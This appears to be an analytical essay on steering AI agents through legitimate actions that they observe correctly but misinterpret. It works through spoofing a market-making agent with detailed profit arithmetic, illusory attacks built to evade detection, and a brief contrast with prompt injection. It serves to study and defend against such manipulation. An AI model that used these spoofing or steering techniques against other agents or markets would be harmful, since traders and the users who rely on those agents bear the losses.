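# Steering AI agents by shaping what they observe through legitimate actions

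## Agents, observations and an example from a market

An AI agent is a software system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Since its choices depend on what it observes, anyone who can change its surroundings has some influence over what it does. An adversary can gain influence by rewriting the agent's code, tampering with a sensor or planting instructions in its input. The adversary can also take an action that the rules allow, which the agent observes accurately but draws the wrong conclusion from. Steering an agent, in this sense, means changing what it does by changing what it observes, without tampering with the agent or its inputs. People did this to one another long before AI, for example by betting heavily on a weak hand in poker.

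Many AI agents that someone might want to steer now trade in financial markets. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that in September 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood began giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. A customer can tell the agent in plain English to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold.

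### From observation to action

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI agents, notes that no definition of the term is widely accepted. It loosely describes agents as systems that can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so, affect the world with little human mediation, and behave as if they were pursuing an objective. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), is much broader and covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving an environment and acting on it, including a thermostat. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) is stricter and includes only systems that can do most of a task on their own, though they may still turn to a person for critical decisions.

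An agent never observes the full state of the world. It receives an observation, such as a game board, a feed of posts or a list of orders, and uses it to form a belief, which is an estimate of the parts of the state it cannot see. Some agents represent this belief as an explicit probability, while in others it lies somewhere in the weights of a neural network and can be inferred only from the agent's behaviour. The agent then takes whichever action looks best under that belief. Steering works on the inference from observation to belief, which can go wrong even when the observation is correct.

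An agent could protect itself by disregarding everything that other parties produce, but it would then have very little information. Tomorrow's price depends on what other people will want to buy, and an agent can't directly observe an opponent's plan. When Robinhood (2026) first opened its platform to agents, one of its examples was a pet owner who asks an agent for a durable, five-star dog toy at no more than $30. The agent can't test the toy, so it has to rely on a star rating produced by strangers. In the same announcement, Robinhood warns that agents may act on incomplete or outdated information and may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one. Its safeguards include a separate account for the agent and optional approval of purchases. These limit how much a misled agent can lose, but they don't establish whether a toy with five stars is good.

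### The order book

*Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015) precisely defines the few trading terms needed for most of what follows. A limit order is a commitment to buy up to a stated quantity at no more than a stated price, or to sell up to a stated quantity at no less than a stated price. If a matching order is already waiting, a trade happens at once. Otherwise the new order stays in the order book, the displayed list of unfilled buy and sell orders, until another trader takes it or its owner cancels it. Honest traders routinely cancel orders because prices move and leave their old orders out of date.

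The highest price among the waiting buy orders is the bid, and the lowest among the waiting sell orders is the ask. Prices move in steps of one tick, and quantities come in lots. The tick was one cent for the Nasdaq stocks that Gould and Bonart studied. A market maker is a trader who quotes a bid and an ask together. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, describes the gap between the two prices as the market maker's compensation for absorbing temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers.

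Traders condense the book into a single number, the imbalance:

I = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

It runs from −1, when all waiting orders are orders to sell, to 1, when all are orders to buy. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) gives a reason why it should predict prices. If orders arrive and disappear at the same rate on both sides, the shorter queue runs out first, and the price moves in that queue's direction. The price therefore tends to fall when the book is heavy with sell orders.

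Gould and Bonart tested this on ten Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014, using the queues at the best prices, and found the relationship in all ten. For Microsoft their fitted curve is

probability that the next move is up = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.01 + 2.49 I))

This is a belief in the sense above, computed from one observation. For Microsoft, a balanced book gives an even chance and an imbalance of −0.75 gives about 13.5%, so an agent that trades the stock has good reason to read the book. For Google, whose shares cost far more and so spanned many more ticks, the same imbalance lowers the probability only to about 41%.

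### Sixty lots to sell

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market to test controls on trading agents. In one setting, quotes shift by two ticks whenever the imbalance passes 0.4 in either direction. The researchers chose this rule for the test and did not estimate it from market data. A smaller version can be worked through by hand.

In this example, a share is worth $10.00, a tick is one cent and a lot is 100 shares, so a one-tick price difference on one lot (a "tick-lot") is worth $1. The agent is a market maker and the only trader in the book. It bids $9.99 for 10 lots and asks $10.01 for 10 lots, and it lowers both quotes by two ticks whenever I falls below −0.4. The adversary wants to buy 10 lots.

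| Step | Event | Lots to buy | Lots to sell | I | Agent's bid / ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent quotes both sides | 10 | 10 | 0 | $9.99 / $10.01 |
| 2 | The adversary enters an order to sell 60 lots at $10.01 | 10 | 70 | −60/80 = −0.75 | $9.99 / $10.01 |
| 3 | The agent lowers its quotes by two ticks | 10 | 70 | −0.75 | $9.97 / $9.99 |
| 4 | The adversary buys the agent's 10 lots at $9.99 | 10 | 60 | −50/70 = −0.71 | $9.97 / none |
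| 5 | The adversary cancels its 60 lots; the agent renews its quotes | 10 | 10 | 0 | $9.99 / $10.01 |

The adversary paid $9.99 per share instead of $10.01, which saved it two ticks on each of 10 lots, or 20 tick-lots ($20). The agent is $20 worse off than it should have been, because it lost $10 by selling one cent below the share's worth instead of earning $10 by selling one cent above it.

Sixty lots was more than the adversary needed. With L lots on each side of the book and a trigger at −t, an added sell order of d lots triggers the agent when d / (2L + d) > t, that is, when d > 2Lt / (1 − t). Here the order had to exceed 13.3 lots, so 14 would have been enough. Deeper books require larger orders, and in the simulator, which has 30 lots on each side, the order must exceed 40 lots.

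The agent received messages that someone had entered an order to sell 60 lots at $10.01, that 10 lots had traded at $9.99, and that the owner of the 60 lots had cancelled the order. Each message was correct in price, size and time. The sell order was also binding while it stood, so anyone could have bought the 60 lots at $10.01 and the adversary would have had to deliver them. But the agent wrongly inferred that the sell side of the book reflected a real wish to sell, and that the price was therefore likely to fall. No data integrity check would have caught this, because the data was accurate. Traders call the practice spoofing, and US law forbids it when the trader intends from the start to cancel. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes the same sequence in real markets and notes that manipulation through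 real trades is hard to detect because it looks legal.

The adversary's one market risk was that somebody would take the 60 lots. Suppose good news lifts the share's worth to $10.10 while the order stands, and faster traders buy all 60 lots at $10.01. The adversary loses nine ticks on 60 lots, or $540. If it gains $20 when no such news comes, it breaks even when the chance of the news is one in 28. The chance will rarely be that high in the second or two that the order stands.

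Still, orders close to the best price risk being filled. In ABIDES, a separate simulated market with 1,116 trading programs, Nandi and colleagues ran a probe that displayed orders for about five seconds at a time and then cancelled them. When the orders were one tick behind the best price, other traders took 5 to 9 lots from each display. At five ticks behind, they took less than one lot, but the orders also had much less effect on the price.

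### What the agent could have done

The agent had at least six other options. These are the possible defences against this kind of steering, in markets and elsewhere, and each has a drawback.

The agent could have defeated the adversary completely by ignoring the order book, but it would have lost the information the book contains. In Gould and Bonart's tests on fresh data, the imbalance between buy and sell orders improved predictions of the next price move's direction by about 50 to 60% over a coin toss for low-priced stocks such as Microsoft, and by 10 to 30% for high-priced ones.

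The agent could have discounted the signal, for instance by moving the trigger from −0.4 to −0.8. The adversary would then need more than 80 lots, so its 60 would not be enough. But genuine imbalances that strong are much less common than mild ones, so the agent would seldom use the signal. A broker or exchange can also discount the signal for the agent, by hiding part of the book or by capping what one account may display. Whether a cap works depends on its size. Nandi and colleagues use a default of twice the quantity at the best price. In the ten-lot book that allows 20 lots, which gives an imbalance of −0.5 and still triggers the agent. A cap of 10 lots gives an imbalance of −0.33, which is too weak to trigger it.

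A fee of more than 33 cents on each cancelled lot would make the signal cost more than the $20 it saved. Honest market makers would also pay the fee whenever they updated a quote. An exchange could ration orders instead. One control in *TradeGauntlet* rejects new orders from an account that has placed at least 20 orders and has recently cancelled more than 90% of its orders.

Waiting has no drawback for the agent except delay. If it acts only on imbalances that last, the adversary must leave its 60 lots exposed for longer. Suppose the good news in the earlier calculation, which lifts the share to $10.10, has a one in 1,000 chance of arriving in any given second. The adversary then breaks even if its lots are exposed for about 36 seconds. The agent would have to wait longer than that to make the manipulation unprofitable, but a genuine imbalance may move the price within a few seconds.

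The agent could have checked another source, such as recent trades, the same share on another exchange, or the news. This helps to the extent that the adversary cannot cheaply shape that source too. Completed trades are better evidence than displayed orders because trading with strangers costs money.

Finally, the agent could have carried on as before and relied on punishment. If the authorities catch one use of the trick in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $2,000 to deter a gain of $20. The authorities also have to distinguish the adversary's cancellation from an honest one, but the two can look identical in the record.

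### Best response and equilibrium

Judging any of these options requires accounting for how the adversary will adjust to it. In game theory, a party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other parties do. In an equilibrium, every party is playing a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing its action alone.

The example as it stands is not an equilibrium. If the agent always follows the imbalance, the adversary does best to display false orders. But once the adversary always does this, the agent does best to ignore those orders. Displaying them then brings the adversary only risk, so it stops. With no false orders left in the book, the agent does best to follow the imbalance again.

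The two sides reach an equilibrium only if both mix their behaviour. Suppose that lowering its quotes saves the agent $10 when the selling interest is genuine and costs it $20 when it is false, and that the risk of having to deliver costs the adversary $5 per display on average. If the agent follows the signal a quarter of the time, the adversary expects to gain a quarter of the agent's $20 loss, which just covers its $5. If a third of the sell-heavy books are false, the agent expects to gain two thirds of $10 and lose a third of $20, which comes to zero. Neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour, so this is an equilibrium. An agent with a fixed rule, like the one in the table, follows the signal every time, so the adversary collects $20 from every false display.

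If a fee raises the adversary's cost from $5 to $10 per display, the agent follows the signal half the time in the new equilibrium, up from a quarter. But a third of the sell-heavy books are still false, and the agent still gains nothing on balance from reading them. The false orders stop and the signal becomes useful again only when the cost passes $20.

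## What counts as a misleading but valid signal

The order to sell 60 lots misled the market maker even though every message about it was correct. Four conditions describe what happened, and together they define a misleading valid signal:

1. Permission: the rules allow the author to take an action of this kind.
2. Accuracy: the agent receives a correct record of the action.
3. Error: the agent infers something from the record that is false, or that the record does not support.
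4. Purpose: the author took the action so that the agent would make this inference.

An action counts as permitted if that type of action is allowed, whatever its purpose. An exchange lets any of its traders enter and cancel orders, so the 60-lot order counts as permitted even though spoofing is illegal in the US.

An agent that works with probabilities meets the error condition when its estimates are wrong. Gould and Bonart's curve for Microsoft reflects the mix of honest and false orders in the market in 2014. If an adversary now creates strong imbalances far more often than anyone did then, the curve is wrong and an agent that relies on it is overconfident. If the agent has correctly estimated the new share of false orders and allowed for it, it will still lose money on some of them, but it is taking a known risk, so the adversary has steered it without misleading it.

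### What falls outside the definition

Each of the following cases lacks at least one condition.

| Case | What is missing |
|---|---|
| A thief enters the 60-lot order through a stolen account | Permission |
| An intruder changes the prices in the agent's data feed | Accuracy, and permission too |
| A seller posts an untrue review of his own product | Accuracy |
| An agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page | Error, because the agent draws no conclusion about the world |
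| An investor really wants to sell, and the agent infers that the price will fall | Error, because the record supports the inference |
| A trader cancels an honest order when news arrives | Purpose |

The table includes the untrue review because a website can accurately record a false statement. The website correctly shows that somebody posted five stars, but the product does not deserve them. A statement therefore counts as accurate only if someone made it and its content is true. An order is a commitment, so it has no content that could be true or false.

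Paltering is misleading people with true statements. A man selling a car with an unreliable engine might answer a question about it by saying that the car started at once that morning, in the frost. This is true, but he chose to say it so that the buyer would conclude that the engine is sound. Paltering meets all four conditions, with statements in place of orders. An agent that checks each statement against the facts will catch a liar but not this seller, because he misleads by leaving out the engine's problems.

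Instructions hidden in text are a different problem, known as prompt injection. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan, traces it to language models taking in trusted instructions and untrusted data together and confusing the two. The agent may make a false inference here too, that the instruction came from its user, but the remedies differ. A model that never obeyed text from a web page would be immune to prompt injection, but it would still read the 60-lot order as a sign that somebody wanted to sell. Schneier also complains that agents' observations lack authentication and integrity. Authentication would stop an intruder who alters the price feed, but it would not stop the 60-lot order, which would carry a valid signature even if the exchange signed every message cryptographically.

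Whether a poker bluff counts as a misleading but valid signal depends on how the opponent interprets large bets. A player who takes every large bet as proof of a strong hand will fold to a bluff, and all four conditions hold. A better player allows for bluffs: if a third of an opponent's large bets are bluffs and she puts the chance of a bluff at one in three, her belief is well supported even when she folds the better hand. The same distinction applies to slow play, in which a player bets little on a strong hand so that others think it is weak and stay in.

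### Real trades and cancelled orders

An earlier attempt to map this territory drew one of its lines straight through the examples from finance. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, looked at cases in which an agent that can do well in some situations harms its own interests because of what other agents do. Malice is not required. He sorted these failures into five classes:

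- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals clash, for instance by wasting money in a bidding contest for a shared resource.
- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of how others can influence the system.
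- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence.
- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the system on which the victim runs, and changes its rewards, inputs or outputs directly.

In momentum ignition, a trader starts a price movement so that others will join it. Manheim classifies the tactic by how the trader starts the movement. If the trader uses real trades, Manheim counts it as adversarial optimisation, because the system has actually changed and the victim misinterprets the change. If the trader posts orders and quickly cancels them, Manheim counts it as input spoofing and calls the orders "false evidence".

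The messages about those orders are accurate, so "false" is the wrong word for them. Both versions meet the four conditions. Manheim's distinction is still useful, because real trades expose the adversary to much larger losses. Suppose, with invented prices, that an adversary buys 10 lots at an average of $10.03 and pushes up the price. If trend-following programs join in, the adversary sells at an average of $10.08 and gains $50. If nobody follows, it has to sell into a thin market at an average of $9.97 and loses $60. The trick then makes money on average only if others follow more than about 55% of the time. The trader with the 60-lot order lost nothing when the trick failed, unless somebody took the order.

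Some filtering also fits the definition. Manheim gives the example of a trader who uses a private venue to hide a transaction from others. If the rules allow this, the public record is still accurate about what it covers, but an agent that reads it will wrongly conclude that no large trader is selling. This misleads the agent in the same way as the car seller's answer misleads the buyer. Manheim points out that selectively hiding data can have much the same effect as inventing it, which matters in systems where nobody can insert arbitrary false data.

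### Illusory attacks

An attacker who does alter the agent's observations can sometimes leave it nothing to notice. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, started from a weakness of earlier attacks of this kind: the altered observations formed sequences that the normal world would not produce, so a detector could flag them. Their attacker may replace any observation, but has to keep the agent's whole history of observations and actions statistically close to normal. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. An ε-illusory attack does as much harm as possible while satisfying

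KL(normal history ‖ attacked history) ≤ ε

In a perfect illusory attack the divergence is zero, and no test that the agent runs on its own history can beat guessing.

The smallest example has two possible states, which occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent sees the state, picks one of two actions and receives a reward, which averages 1 if nobody interferes. A crude attacker always shows the wrong state. This cuts the average reward to 0, but the agent now sees the rarer state two thirds of the time, so over repeated rounds it can tell that something is wrong. The perfect illusory attacker always lies in the rarer state and lies half the time in the more common one. The agent then sees the rarer state in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of rounds, the same as without an attack. It is wrong about the state in two thirds of rounds, and its average reward falls to 1/6 rather than 0 because the attacker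 gives up some damage to stay hidden.

A trader could make the same trade-off with false orders by matching their size, timing and cancellation rate to those of honest orders. The agent might then find the two attacks equally hard to detect. Illusory attacks still fall outside the definition, because they give the agent an observation that doesn't match the actual state of the world. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control would expose the mismatch, and Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting hardware and whole systems. In the order book, a second feed wouldn't help even if it were perfectly secure, because it would show the same 60 lots.

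### Changing the signal or changing the fact

Manheim's contrast between false evidence and a real change in the system suggests a test for harder cases. The test is to identify the quantity the agent is estimating and ask whether the adversary changed that quantity or only the evidence about it.

*Google Maps Hacks* (Weckert, 2020) describes how the artist Simon Weckert transported 99 second-hand smartphones in a handcart, which turned a green street red on Google Maps and sent drivers along other routes. Google Maps estimates traffic from the movement of phones. Each phone really was on that street, moving at walking pace, so the record was accurate. But the inference that the phones meant a line of slow cars was false, and Weckert set out to produce it. Real traffic changed only when the rerouting began to keep cars away from the clear street.

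Weckert got the idea from a May Day demonstration in Berlin three years earlier. Android Authority quotes him as saying that Google Maps showed a huge jam there although no cars were nearby. The demonstrators had sent the same kind of signal without meaning to mislead anyone. Google's software made the same mistake both times, so only the purpose condition separates the two events. The difference hardly matters for repairing the software, since a fix for crowds might well work on handcarts too. It matters more for deterrence, because the threat of punishment can deter an adversary but not a crowd that means no harm.

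Amazon's Project Nessie looks similar at first. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint (FTC, 2023) alleges that Amazon found in the early 2010s that competitors' pricing software often followed its price increases, and then built an algorithm to predict which increases they would match. According to the complaint, Nessie raised prices where a match was likely, and Amazon kept selling at the higher price once the rival had followed. The FTC puts the extra profit for 2016 to 2018 at more than $1 billion. An Amazon spokesman told Insurance Journal (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, that Amazon used it to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company abandoned it years ago.

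On the FTC's account, Amazon changed the fact its rivals' software was estimating, which was the price Amazon charged. In April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices that Nessie had set, for almost $194 million. A rival could infer that it might raise its own price without losing customers to Amazon, and that was correct as long as Amazon kept its price up. The error condition is therefore not met. Amazon steered the rivals' software without misleading it, and shoppers paid the higher prices. If Amazon had raised a price, waited for the rival to follow and then cut the price again to take the rival's customers, the initial increase would have been a misleading valid signal.

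Real prices, like real trades, also carry risk. According to the FTC, rivals often took time to follow Amazon's price increases, which left Amazon temporarily more expensive, and Amazon judged the increases worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20% of the time. If 20% was the break-even point, an increase that nobody followed cost Amazon about a quarter of what a successful one earned.

No court has yet decided whether any of this was unlawful. The law firm BCLP reports that the district court found the Nessie claim plausible enough to proceed under the ban on unfair methods of competition. A researcher quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Pricing in the Spotlight* thinks Nessie was testing whether competitors used simple rules that copy price increases, and that nobody should mistake this for price fixing. Judge John Chun has scheduled the trial for March 29, 2027, according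 to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Rhodes (2026) writes in *Price Fixing* that the two sides filed answers to each other's pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, and that replies are due on December 23. The trial date could still move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over it that began when a California judge called the January start of another Amazon trial unrealistic.

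George Santos, a former US congressman, sent signals about a fact that he himself decided. Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, listed one on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. A "Yes" contract pays out if the event happens, so its price serves as a running estimate of the probability. The sequence of events appears in Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026):

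| Date | What Santos did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 12–22 | Bought Yes contracts | |
| February 22 | Asked on the social network X what kind of suit he should wear to the address | Yes rose sharply within hours; he sold |
| February 23 | Posted that his trip had become a nightmare and that weather might cancel the event | Yes fell |
| Hours later | Insisted in a video that he would attend | Yes rose; about 40 minutes after the video he began to buy No contracts |
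| February 24 | Posted that watching from an airport television had not been the plan | No rose; he sold |

On July 31, 2026, the CFTC settled its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. George Santos gave up about $17,500 in profit, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban. He did not admit wrongdoing (Marcelo, 2026, *George Santos agrees to $35,000 settlement in federal probe over Kalshi trades*). Kalshi also imposed a lifetime ban and a penalty of $71,356, about four times the profit it calculated (Kalshi, 2026, *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action*).

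Santos made his money by changing the signal. He sold into price swings in both directions and did not need to hold either position until the outcome was known. Not all of his posts fit the definition. Kalshi found that some were false or misleading, and a false post fails the accuracy condition. The question about the suit comes closest to paltering. It asserted nothing, so it could not be false, but readers who didn't know that he held Yes contracts gave it more weight than it deserved. The video is the hardest to classify. His announcement that he would attend was truthful if he meant it, but he could make it wrong an hour later by changing his mind, so nobody can tell from the record alone whether it was accurate.

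### When the rules change

All of this depends on which actions are permitted, and that can change. If an exchange banned a type of order it now allows, the order would no longer count as a valid signal, even though the order and the agent's mistake would be the same. A concept that depends on such rules seems like a poor foundation for a theory of how agents go wrong.

The objection has force against the word "legitimate", which can mean three things. An action is technically valid if the system accepts and processes it, permitted if the venue's rules allow it, and legal if the law does. Only technical validity affects what the agent observes, since an accepted order reaches its feed even if the rules forbid it. The agent's error is therefore the same before and after a ban, and an experiment can measure it without settling any legal question. A ban changes who can act against the adversary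 and may change whether the adversary tries at all. Some rules are enforced by the system itself. If an exchange's software rejects any order above 10 lots, the 60-lot order never enters the book and the agent has no signal to misread.

The three questions can have different answers for years. The FTC says Amazon ran its pricing tool Nessie from 2015 to 2019. Amazon was technically able to set its own prices then, and a rival's software had to respond to them the same day, but a court may rule on their legality some eight years after the tool was last used.

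The answers also differ between actions in the Santos case. Posting about a suit was an ordinary use of X. Kalshi's systems accepted his trades, but its Rule 5.17(z) bars anyone with any influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale". The law is narrower. The passage of the Commodity Exchange Act quoted in Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance". If Santos had quietly bought No contracts and stayed at home, he would have changed the outcome without sending a misleading message, but he would still have broken Kalshi's rule. An insider trading charge would probably have failed because, as Akin Gump explain, he could not misappropriate information about his own plans from himself. The manipulation charge rested partly on his efforts to move the price. Kalshi can enforce its rule without proving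 any such effort, but the rule also covers people who did not plan to deceive anyone and did not know it applied to them.

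## How far true signals can move a rational observer

The market maker that lost $20 to the 60-lot order followed a fixed rule and never considered why somebody might want to display 60 lots. A more capable agent would consider it, and one could argue that an agent that reasons well enough is immune to steering:

1. It knows that other parties choose the signals they send.
2. It knows what those parties want and what they are able to do.
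3. It therefore discounts each signal by the right amount.
4. So nobody can fool it on average.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a person and an AI assistant who share a goal, where the assistant can make the person's observations less informative. It proves that she can keep her beliefs calibrated if she knows the assistant's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. For example, 30% of the things she considers 30% likely will turn out to be true. She can also stay calibrated without knowing the policy if she has calibrated probabilities over the policies the assistant might have. The interference makes her less certain but doesn't bias her beliefs. The proof doesn't depend on the shared goal, so it also covers an adversary's policy.

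The reasoning is therefore sound, but it protects the agent less than it seems to, because an adversary can change what the agent does without making any of its beliefs false.

### Signal jamming

In signal jamming, one party distorts the evidence that another relies on, and the other party knows it. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled a manager whose talent neither he nor his employers know. Employers see only his output, which is the sum of three things:

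output = talent + effort + luck

In Holmstrom's model, a manager's future pay depends on employers' estimate of his talent. Extra effort looks like talent, so he has a reason to work harder than he otherwise would. But the employers can work out how much effort a manager in his position will make, and they subtract it from his output. If they expect effort worth 4 units and see an output of 104, they treat it as 100. The effort doesn't improve his reputation, and Holmstrom writes that the manager "cannot fool the market" but is "trapped". Without the effort, his output would be 100, the employers would still subtract 4, and they would lower their estimate of his talent.

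Effort to appear able isn't necessarily wasted, since the work also produces something. Holmstrom found that under narrow conditions, career concerns even lead people to work the efficient amount. His example of pure waste is students who work hard for grades when schooling has no use except to reveal ability.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) shows the waste more plainly. In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by skipping investments that outsiders can't see, such as better customer service, which the accounts may record as an ordinary cost. If a company's shares have a discount rate of 10%, and investors raise their forecast for every later year by 50 cents for each extra dollar it earns now, that extra dollar adds $5 to its market value. By Stein's formula, a manager about to sell a tenth of his shares in this company will give up as much as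 $1.83 of next year's earnings to report one more dollar this year, while a manager who never sold would give up at most $1.10.

Investors foresee this and correct for it, so they don't overpay, but the company is still worth less than it could be. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers stopped inflating earnings and investors stopped correcting for it, but then managers could fool investors by inflating earnings again.

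Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, applied the idea to competition between firms. A newcomer doesn't know how profitable it will be in a market, so it uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. The established firm cuts its prices to interfere with this inference, even though the newcomer already knows everything relevant about the established firm.

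*Predatory Pricing*, an economic and legal analysis, describes a similar case in the American coffee trade. In 1971 Procter & Gamble began testing its Folger brand in a few eastern cities, where General Foods' Maxwell House was dominant. General Foods cut its price there to below its average variable cost, and at times to below the cost of the raw beans. In Syracuse it kept the price that low for seven of nine quarters. Procter & Gamble could see the price cuts, but it couldn't tell how many people would buy Folger at normal prices. Procter & Gamble took eight years to complete its expansion into the East, a delay that internal documents showed General Foods wanted. The Federal Trade Commission nonetheless found the pricing lawful in 1984, because it judged General Foods to lack market power.

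On this account, Procter & Gamble believed nothing false about demand for its coffee, and General Foods steered it by keeping it ignorant. *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (Rasmusen, 1997) works out when such a strategy succeeds. In its model, the established firm knows whether the market is large or small, and the rival has to judge from the established firm's revenue. In an example with invented profits, the rival gains $4 million by entering a large market and loses $6 million by entering a small one, and half of all markets are small. If revenue reflected market size, the rival would enter only the large markets and gain $2 million on average. But if the established firm always holds its revenue down to the level of a small market, the rival learns nothing from it. The rival would then lose $1 million on average by entering, so it correctly stays out, even though half of the markets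 it avoids are large.

The rival's discounting limits how many large markets the established firm can disguise. If only a quarter of markets are small, a rival that learns nothing expects to gain $1.5 million and enters. The established firm can then disguise only half of the large markets. If it disguised more, the rival would disregard low revenues altogether.

Some distortions inform the observer. When a monopoly is valuable enough, the established firm in Rasmusen's model may cut its revenue in a small market so far that no firm would do the same in a large one, which proves that the market is small. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) has a similar model, in which managers cut investment to show that their company's troubles are temporary.

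### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far someone can move a perfectly rational observer by choosing what evidence she will see. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

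Without evidence the judge acquits everyone. A perfect test would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with a test that flags all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. He commits to this test in advance and has to report the result honestly. The judge knows how the test works and why he chose it. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
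|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Each flagged defendant has an even chance of being guilty, which just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts all 60 although she knows that only 30 are guilty. (If she acquitted at even odds, the prosecutor would flag slightly fewer innocent people.)

He can't go any further, because a rational observer's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief she started with:

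0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

When there are two possible states, this limits how often anyone can make the observer act. If she starts at probability p and acts once her belief reaches t, she will act at most p/t of the time. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A judge who required 80% certainty would convict at most 37.5% of defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can't commit to a test never gains more than one who can, so the limit holds for less trustworthy senders too.

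The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting once the probability of guilt reaches a threshold. If she instead set a fine in proportion to that probability, the average fine would be the same whatever test he chose, because higher fines after incriminating results would exactly offset lower fines after favorable ones.

The judge would also remove the prosecutor's advantage if she could bind herself to acquit whenever any doubt remained. The prosecutor would then do best to use a perfect test. For this to work, the judge would have to acquit even when the evidence left her 99% sure of guilt.

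### Who is harmed

The prosecutor has steered the judge without making her decisions worse. She would acquit everyone without the test and be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the test she is still right about 70 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 40 are innocent. More generally, an observer who reads a signal correctly and is free to ignore it does no worse on average than she would without it. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that people are probably not fully rational if persuasion systematically harms them in practice.

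The judge gets 30 more cases wrong than she would with a perfect test. Whether that harms her depends on which comparison is fair, and a prosecutor who could have run the perfect test has deprived her of better information.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour because the observer is watching. In Stein's model, investors interpret earnings correctly, but managers sacrifice good investments because they know investors are looking at earnings. If current earnings affected the share price less, managers would sacrifice less. Emmons and colleagues note that the classic theorem on the value of information applies to a single decision-maker, and that in games with competing interests, more shared information can leave every player worse off.

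More importantly for AI agents, the guarantee covers only the observer's own goals. The test leads the judge to convict 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. If the public considers a wrongful conviction four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the harm from her mistakes rises from 30 units to 120, while her share of correct verdicts stays the same. A judge who shared the public's view would convict only at 80% certainty, and then no test could leave the public worse off on average. Similarly, if an agent buys whatever is more likely than not to be good, but its user would want to be 80% sure, a seller can exploit the difference between the two thresholds without lowering the agent's share of correct guesses.

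### A market maker that expects spoofing

Spoofing differs from the judge's case because traders who spoof don't announce how they choose their orders. Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) found in *Spoofing in Equilibrium* that spoofing can survive even when the market maker knows all about it, provided that honest traders sometimes cancel orders too.

In the model, an asset is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and some traders know which. Competition makes the market maker set each price at the asset's expected value given the orders it has seen, so it breaks even on average. Honest traders sometimes cancel an order because their needs change. Other traders can place a second order, so they can enter an order to sell, cancel it and then buy.

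The model's formula gives round numbers for the following market. Half of the traders know the asset's value, and half of the honest orders end in cancellation. A fifth of the traders can return, and half of those, or a tenth of all traders, spoof. Somebody who simply buys pays 0.5, because there is an even chance that the buyer knows the asset is worth 1. When the market maker sees a cancelled sell order and then a buy order, there are two explanations:

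- With probability 40%, one spoofer placed both orders. The only real interest is in buying, so the expected value is 0.5.
- With probability 60%, two honest traders placed them. Their opposite orders offset each other, so the expected value is 0.

The market maker therefore charges 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the spoofer saves 0.3. Since the 40% figure is correct, the spoofer has steered the market maker without misleading it. The market maker could stop this only by charging honest buyers too much, and a competitor would then undercut it.

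This market maker's price moves in proportion to its belief, which would have protected the judge. It doesn't protect the market maker, because each spoofer chooses which way to push the price. Spoofers who want to buy push it down first, and those who want to sell push it up, so the price can be fair on average while every spoofer trades at a favorable one.

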